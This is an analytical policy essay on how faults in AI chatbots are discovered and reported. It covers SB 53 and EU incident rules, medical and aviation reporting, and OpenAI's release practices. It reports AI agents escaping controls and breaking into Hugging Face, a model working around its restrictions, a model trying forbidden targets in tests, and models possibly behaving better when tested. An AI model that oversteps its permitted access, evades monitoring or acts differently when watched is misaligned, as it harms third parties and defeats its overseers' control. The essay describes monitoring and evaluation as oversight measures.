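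Under the EU's definition, each serious bleed could count. But blood thinners cause bleeding anyway. If 2% of these patients would have had a serious bleed during the year without the chatbot's advice, doctors would see 2,100 cases instead of 2,000, spread over many hospitals. The doctors would have no reason to ask about a chatbot, so the company would have no injury to report.

A pharmacist might notice the wrong answer and post it. The company would then know about the error but not whom the error had harmed, if anyone. Since a serious incident requires actual harm, the company could correct the answer without telling the AI Office. Finding the injuries would mean comparing medical records, and Article 55 does not clearly require a company to arrange that whenever it finds a mistake.

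### What the company discovers and how it classifies it

Companies can report only what they know about, and they make the first decision about whether it qualifies. For any kind of harm, the number of reports is roughly:

**reports = harmful events × share discovered × share classed as reportable × share reported**

Suppose two companies' chatbots each cause 1,000 harmful events. One company looks hard and discovers 40% of them, and the other discovers 5%. Both classify half of the events they discover as reportable, and report all of those. The careful company would file 200 reports and the careless one 25, so a regulator who compared them by number of reports would conclude that the careless company was eight times safer.

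The deadline also depends on when the developer discovers the incident. The enacted law, which Counsel Stack also reproduces, allows 15 days from discovery, although an analysis for the California State Assembly describes the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself. The law does not define discovery. If an engineer sees strange activity in a log and a manager understands it three weeks later, the company could argue that the 15 days began when the manager understood it. If the company never looks at the log, the 15 days may never begin.

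The penalty may be too small to change this. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a large developer that fails to report can owe up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue over it. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million, so smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but not the same penalty. If a company thought the state had a 5% chance of discovering an unreported incident, the expected penalty would be at most $50,000, far less than a report could cost it if the report led to a lawsuit.

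SB 53 offers some protection against developers withholding information about risks. It forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose catastrophic risks, and it requires large developers to regularly send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. The summaries are confidential, but they give officials some information about models the public cannot access.

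Members of the public can also submit incidents through a confidential portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. The form must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which a bereaved parent could seldom do. A person must also have recognised the fault and connected it to the chatbot before using the portal, so it does little to reveal faults that are missed at either of those steps in the discovery chain.

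### Under-reporting in medicine

Drug regulators have collected reports of side effects for more than half a century, but most side effects are never reported to them. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of reactions reported with the number found by other means. The median under-reporting rate was 94%.

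Serious reactions were not always much better reported. In studies of general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for serious or severe ones. In hospital studies of serious reactions, it was still about 95%.

A regulator cannot correct for this by multiplying every total by 17. The middle half of the studies had under-reporting rates between 82% and 98%, so the right multiplier could easily be anywhere from 6 to 50. Publicity can also raise the number of reports about a drug even when its effects haven't changed.

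López-González, Herdeiro and Figueiras (2009) later reviewed 45 studies of why health professionals do not report adverse drug reactions. In 95% of the studies, one reason was the belief that only severe reactions need reporting. In 72%, professionals feared looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion. AI companies have more reason to hesitate than doctors, because they would be reporting on their own product. SB 53 also lets them report only the most severe events.

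A company has one advantage over a doctor because it keeps most of the conversations and can search them for a pattern once it knows what to look for. Even at a low reporting rate, a few reports can expose a very unusual problem, as they did with thalidomide. A few reports of a chatbot inventing the same strange instruction could also be enough.

### Confidential reports in aviation

Aviation shows that people report much more when they can do so safely. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same terrain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA pilots.

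The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report their mistakes and near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing the reports. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspension for it. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and airlines and other operators must report accidents separately.

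NASA now receives about 100,000 reports a year and publishes many of them in a searchable database, where pilots can learn from others' mistakes. Because the reports are voluntary, NASA warns that they cannot show how often a problem occurs. They are mainly useful for revealing kinds of problem that nobody had thought to count.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared for Governor Newsom, recommended mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, citing aviation and healthcare as examples, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. California's SB 53 includes both kinds of report, but companies receive no immunity for submitting them. The state's Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may share reports with state agencies, the legislature or the federal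 government.

Immunity would also be harder to arrange for AI companies. A pilot who nearly hit a mountain knows that nobody died, but a chatbot company that finds 10,000 dangerous answers in its logs usually does not know whether anybody acted on them, so it could not say whether it was reporting near misses or injuries. If the law protected both kinds of report, a company could escape penalties for serious harm by reporting quickly.

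### Databases built from news

Researchers and governments also keep public lists of AI incidents, which cover harms that fall below SB 53's threshold. But several of the best-known lists rely largely on news articles, so they mostly contain faults that have already passed every step of the discovery chain.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of this kind. Its entry *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* describes scientists' conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Software generated the summary and the explanation of why the event counts as an incident, and the page carries a notice that its contents should not be treated as the OECD's official view.

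The entry exists because the scientists chose to share their transcripts with journalists. It cannot include the conversations that Kevin Esvelt withheld or the name of the company that hired Relman. A similar discovery by a scientist who told only the company would have no entry.

The entry also leaves out some uncertainty by omitting the companies' objections and the experts' doubts about amateurs. It lists death and injury among the types of harm, but its only real-world example is a person whom police arrested while he was allegedly planning an attack. A count of deaths based on such labels would therefore include one that nobody has reported.

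These lists can still help researchers find examples and notice that several companies' products share a fault. They are less reliable for comparing how often different kinds of harm occur. If newspapers report one in ten court filings with invented citations and one in 100,000 wrong answers about tenancy law, the lists will overstate the number of such filings relative to tenancy errors by a factor of 10,000. A yearly rise in entries may mean that AI is causing more harm or that editors have become more interested in the subject.

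The EU's Code of Practice partly relies on the same material. It asks companies to look for serious incidents in media and police reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easier for users and others to report them. This should stop a company from ignoring a fault that is already public, but it does little to uncover faults that nobody has noticed.

### The first reports and California's proposals

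No data from SB 53's incident reports appear to have been published yet. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, and *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, a State of California page that tracks reports owed to the legislature, lists none as filed. Few events meet the law's definition, so a total close to zero would be unsurprising and would be weak evidence of how often chatbots cause harm.

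On 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations for changing the law. Four outside experts advised on the proposals, which include wider incident reporting, independent safety testing during training and after release, and power for the state to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

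The shorter deadline would help officials respond while an attack was still under way. It would do much less about late discovery. In the Hugging Face affair, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack 55 days after they first accessed the internet, and made its public disclosure a day later.

Other recommendations could expose more incidents. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, who may know about internal faults and have less to lose by reporting them. The state would license the independent auditors and might assign them to companies, so that companies could not choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

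None of these proposals is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on incident reporting. But the recommendations cover only catastrophic risk, not harms such as discrimination and threats to children's mental health. The panel responds that a system of qualified auditors would make it easier to test models for other harms later. It could, because auditors would already have access to the models, but the recommendations would not require anyone to report the suicide or the medical error in the two examples above.

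*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more optimistic about SB 53 as a first step. Since finishing it, one of its writers has joined Cal OES and another has joined Anthropic. The report argues that governments need evidence before they can write good rules for AI, and that laws like SB 53 can produce it if enough information about serious incidents reaches the state. It also treats how incident reports are sorted as one of the choices that will shape the law's effect for years. But if incident reports cover only catastrophes, they will provide evidence about very few of the ways chatbots fail.

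### Arguments against broader duties

Technology companies and their associations opposed even the narrow version. The Chamber of Progress, an industry association, argued that SB 53 would make developers spend resources on hypothetical risks instead of actual harms, the Los Angeles Times reported. This is a stronger objection to the law's risk assessments than to incident reports, which concern things that have happened. It is also an argument for reporting smaller harms, such as a suicide or a bleed, because they are less hypothetical than an attack that kills 50 people.

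Cost is still a fair concern for small developers, which may have to take engineers away from fixing faults to investigate every complaint, while a company with thousands of employees can afford a separate team. California reduced this problem by covering only models that need an enormous amount of computing power, but that threshold also excludes smaller models that can do just as much damage in a conversation with a vulnerable teenager.

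A broad duty could also overwhelm the authorities with reports. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 1.2 million users a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If it had to report every such user, the authorities would receive about 170,000 reports a day. At ten minutes each, reading them would take more than 3,500 people working eight hours a day. Most reports would concern people ChatGPT had not harmed, and each would contain extremely private information.

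Aggregate figures would be cheaper to report and less intrusive. A law could require companies to draw a random sample of conversations in which users expressed suicidal thoughts, have independent clinicians rate the replies, and publish the share that were dangerous. This would correct the weakness in SB 243's count of referrals. It would still miss conversations that the company's classifiers overlooked and harms that officials had not thought to sample.

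Liability is the hardest objection to answer. California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites the company's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times. A firm that expects its reports to become evidence has a reason to investigate less, write less down and interpret the definitions narrowly. But protecting firms from lawsuits would remove one of the few ways bereaved families have learned what a chatbot wrote. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

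Lawmakers could forbid the state to fine a company on the basis of a report it filed promptly and honestly, while leaving victims free to sue and to demand the underlying conversations in court. Companies would still have some reason not to report, because a report could alert victims who did not know that a chatbot was involved, and those victims have the most to gain from publication.

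## The case for and against releasing first and fixing what users find

Reporting laws mostly apply after a chatbot has done serious harm. Companies decide much earlier how many faults to look for themselves and how many to leave for users to find. Post-release discovery is the policy of relying on people to find faults after a system's public release, and on the company to then fix them. OpenAI calls its version iterative deployment. It has defended the idea at length, but after the attack on Hugging Face it changed how it applies the policy.

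### The case for learning from real use

In 2019 OpenAI initially withheld its language model GPT-2 because it worried about malicious use. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company expected at the time that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at all cognitive tasks, would arrive in a sudden leap. Developers could learn little about such a leap from weak systems, so OpenAI practised for it by treating those systems with unusual caution. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. Each would be the best source of lessons for the next, so OpenAI argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

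Much of the argument for releasing first rests on the limits of testing. In July 2026, after an internal model had worked around its controls, OpenAI wrote that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." Staff turned those incidents into new tests and found that improving the model's results on them also made it behave more safely in actual use. They could hardly have written those tests without the incidents.

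OpenAI also argues that gradual release gives society time to adapt. The Tribune's *Balancing capabilities and safeguards crucial for next-gen AI models, says Sam Altman* quotes a September 2026 post by Altman saying that the world needs to understand "how models perform in the real world". For example, lawyers probably learned more about checking citations from a judge's $5,000 fine over invented court cases than from any warning on the chatbot's website, though courts were still finding invented cases two years later.

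Holding back a better chatbot can also harm people. If it would have persuaded someone to see a doctor in time, that person loses a great deal, but nobody will sue the developer for withholding it.

These are good reasons to try a model in real use, but they do not show how many people should take part. In OpenAI's example from July, its own employees found the faults during limited use that the company could pause. That is much stronger evidence for limited trials than for giving a model to hundreds of millions of people at once.

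### What OpenAI changed after the summer of 2026

Altman described the Hugging Face incident as the "biggest single redirection" in OpenAI's safeguards and policy, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and extended its monitoring. Automated monitors must now cover every training run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol learns by trial and reward and uses tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious level is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

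Monitors can greatly shorten the detection lag. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A second case is better evidence, because engineers can prepare for an attack they already know about. In September, a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

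OpenAI also became slower to release models. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, and would at first give only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking functions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's standards. In November, Altman said it would be "very bad" if companies treated the next four years like the last four, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

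The changes mainly concern hacking and loss of control. A monitor for unauthorised access won't detect a chatbot telling a tenant the wrong deadline. To find faults of that kind, OpenAI still depends on its other tests, usage data and users.

### The case against

Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the burden of proof in the company's 2025 account of iterative deployment subtly favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A harm that takes years to appear would almost never meet that standard. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered most of the account very good but strongly disagreed with several of its key assumptions.

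OpenAI's own experience casts doubt on the assumption of gradual progress. Earlier models stopped when they met restrictions, but the long-running model of 2026 kept trying and within an hour found a weakness that let it post its work publicly. Judging by the earlier models, the restrictions would have seemed adequate. OpenAI conceded in its 2025 document that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive", and Altman now says that improvements between successive models are getting faster. A company can learn less about its next model by releasing the current one when the step between them is bigger.

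Some harms remain after the company fixes the fault. OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, but it can't reverse a death or retrieve weapon instructions that someone has copied. In its safety documentation for openly available models, OpenAI acknowledges that it could not revoke access to them after release.

Releasing first also raises the question of consent. People choose to open a chatbot, though many may not realise that they are also helping to test it. Others who are affected have no choice. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's hacking evaluation, and nobody asks the relatives of a user who develops delusions for their consent. *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that the "world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Societies accept some deaths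 in exchange for cars and medicines, but they also have licensing authorities and courts, so manufacturers do not decide alone which deaths are acceptable. In a 2025 document, OpenAI itself says that societies will have to find democratic ways to decide these trade-offs.

Critics also worry that companies will assume a chatbot is safe because no one has reported a fault. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new chatbot has a certain serious fault. If the public would report such a fault within six months 99% of the time, six months without a report lowers that chance to about 0.1%. If the public would report it only 20% of the time, six months without a report lowers the chance only to about 8%, so the company learns little about whether the fault exists.

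The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on thin evidence may adopt useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for better evidence may leave people unprotected. Supporters of iterative deployment can reply that releasing a chatbot produces the evidence. This is true of faults that users recognise and report, but if a chatbot slowly makes its users lonelier, release alone produces little evidence of the harm.

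### Harm before discovery

The two sides disagree partly because they have different faults in mind. A simple formula makes the difference visible:

**harm before discovery = people exposed per day × failure rate × harm per failure × detection lag**

The next table compares two faults, using invented failure rates. The obvious fault lasts five days, about as long as the sycophantic GPT-4o update did. The hidden fault takes 344 days to surface, the time between Alice Carrier's death and her mother's lawsuit.

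| | Obvious fault | Hidden fault |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed per day | 100 million | 100 million |
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Failures per day | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Days before discovery | 5 | 344 |
| Failures before discovery | 500,000 | 344,000 |

The hidden fault is 100 times rarer but causes more than two-thirds as many failures. The obvious fault's failures are also easier to recover from, since most people who receive an absurd compliment laugh and move on. If 1% of the obvious failures and half of the hidden ones did lasting damage, the obvious fault would cause 5,000 lasting harms and the hidden one 172,000.

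It may seem that a larger crowd of users would reduce the harm by finding faults sooner. Let N be the number of people exposed per day, f the failure rate, h the harm per failure and r the share of failures that lead to a public report. Users trigger N × f failures a day, so the first report takes an average of 1/(N × f × r) days. Putting this lag into the formula gives:

**N × f × h × 1/(N × f × r) = h/r**

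If one failure in 10,000 leads to a report, about 10,000 failures will happen before the first report, whether the chatbot has a thousand users or 100 million. With more users, the first report comes sooner only because the failures happen faster.

Some delays do not shrink as the crowd grows. Relatives may need months to find a conversation and hire a lawyer, and a company needs time to make a repair. If this fixed delay is D days, the expected harm becomes:

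**h × (1/r + N × f × D)**

With 1,000 failures a day and a fixed delay of 224 days, the average in the four cases described earlier, the second term adds 224,000 failures to the original 10,000. Doubling the number of users would double the 224,000. In this model, a shorter delay or a more recognisable fault reduces the harm before discovery, but extra users never do.

In the model, one report is enough and r stays the same as the audience grows. But a popular chatbot has more specialists among its users and attracts more journalists, which could raise r. Portrait AI's users had plenty of evidence but no celebrities to spread it. A larger audience therefore matters mainly if it changes who notices a fault or who listens to reports of it, and it may do neither for a fault that people experience in private.

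### Faults that outlast a model

A model may become outdated before a fault in it surfaces. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, found in 2026 that the lead in capability changed hands after a median of about seven weeks. The GPT-4o update was rolled back well within that time. Over 344 days, the lead could change hands about seven times.

However, a model can stay in use after it loses the lead. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in use for about 21 months, so a fault that surfaced after 11 months could have kept harming people for another ten. The seven-week figure is a better guide to how soon developers turn their attention to newer models than to how long a model stays in use.

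When a finding arrives after the company has withdrawn the model, the company can say the problem is in the past. That may be right if one faulty update caused the problem. But if the cause was a training method the company still uses, such as rewarding answers that users like, the model's successor may well have the same fault in a less obvious form.

The most direct evidence would come from running the same test on both models, which OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. It built a simulated hacking evaluation with tempting forbidden targets and told the models to solve the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This suggests a real improvement, but OpenAI wrote the test, the setting was simulated, and a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

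For a fault in conversation, a convincing comparison of the old and new models would test the finished chatbot as well as the API, include wordings the developer had not seen, and run each conversation many times. Suppose the old model failed 10% of the time. If the new one passed all 30 runs, then by the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as 10%, the same as before. After 300 clean runs, the limit would be 1%. If the new model passed the old wordings but failed the new ones, the developer had probably patched the examples without fixing the fault.

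Companies already repeat some tests from model to model. In an August 2026 update to its documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured responses on mental health at the lowest reasoning settings, because most people use those. It also added its first tests dedicated to users under 18. Outsiders could check such comparisons if companies kept retired models available to researchers. If a model is dangerous, the company could provide this access on its own premises.

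### Staged release

There are options between releasing everything at once and releasing nothing. Critics of post-release discovery have proposed several additions that help at different steps of the discovery chain.

| Addition | Main help | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Limits how many people a fault can reach | Rare faults and slow harm |
| Testing before release | Trigger and recognise | Faults that nobody thought to test |
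| Embedded evaluators | Reach inside the company, recognise and tell | Harm in users' lives outside the chat |
| Planned follow-up studies | Connect | Very rare harm, and harm that appears after the study ends |

In a staged release, a company gives a model to a small group first. This works well for obvious faults. Suppose the first group is one million of an eventual 100 million users, and one in 1,000 of them meets the fault each day. There would be 14,000 failures in two weeks. Even if users reported only one failure in 1,000, the company would receive about 14 reports and could fix the fault before the other 99 million people got the model.

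For the hidden fault in the earlier table, the same million people would produce only 10 failures a day, or 140 in two weeks. With one report per 10,000 failures, the chance of receiving any report would be about 1.4%. The company would then release the model to everyone, perhaps with more confidence than before.

The first group may also differ from the people most at risk. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations received Astra first and that paying ChatGPT users and API developers would get it "in the coming days". Those organisations might notice that it mishandles code, but they are unlikely to discover how it answers a lonely teenager. A few days is also too short to find effects that develop slowly.

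### Testing before release

Testers can try inputs that few users would type, and experts can recognise errors that most users would accept. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments protect against blind spots. But a test of the finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development.

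A stronger version would require the company to make a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The company would have to give reasons for believing the system is safe rather than wait for critics to demonstrate danger, which answers Brundage's complaint about the burden of proof. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says that structured safety documents should come before it continues any frontier training run that uses trial and reward. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new capabilities make them harder to write rigorously than in aviation or nuclear power.

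The main objections are cost and delay. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power of the activity it monitors. It also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the company says it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September, at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether rivals followed similar standards. Common rules would reduce that disadvantage. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports stronger public institutions that could evaluate models before release.

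Delay also harms users, but how much depends on what they have in the meantime. If a company tests a chatbot's new personality for another month, people keep the old one and lose little. If it holds back a model that can find security flaws that people and other tools can't, defenders may lose something important.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators could provide reach, the first step of the chain, on the public's behalf by examining models that outsiders cannot use. How much they can tell the public depends on the terms of their access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received equipment and access broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without prior approval, with limited redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators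 should not hold shares in the company they examine.

In November, OpenAI announced four assessments with narrower terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month investigation by a team of six into whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through trial and reward. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers.

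Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). She said employees matter because they tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

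Critics say the larger danger is capture, in which evaluators come to depend on the company they are supposed to check. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors and decides which staff they may meet. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support part of the magazine's criticism. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also describes a useful protection in Apollo's agreement. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish something it learned only from employees, but if OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

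Even fully independent evaluators would have limited time. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Six people each reading 200 a day would need 58 working days for that incident alone. The outside investigators had six days on site and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

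OpenAI's first assessments concern training, internal use and safeguards. They should help most with faults the public cannot reach, and very little with private harm to users or slow changes in their lives. Evaluators would need access to usage data as well as models to find these harms and changes.

### Planned follow-up studies

To detect slow effects, a company can measure people's lives before and after a release instead of waiting for complaints. For effects on learning, this work has started late. More than three years after ChatGPT appeared, Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) reported that no long-term studies had shown how generative AI affects learning. OpenAI had just released a standard framework for such studies, the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite.

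A framework alone doesn't provide findings, and the company that designs it has an interest in what researchers find. Outside researchers could reduce that problem by publishing, before the study begins, the questions, the comparison group and when the results will be released. That would make it harder for the company to drop an unwelcome measure or keep the results private.

Such a study may take a year. Users would lose far more if every release were delayed that long than if an update were delayed for a month, so follow-up studies usually have to run after release. They can still shorten the detection lag if the company agrees in advance what result would make it withdraw a feature and how soon it would act. They also need to begin before most people have the feature, because researchers can't later measure how lonely or skilled those people were without it.
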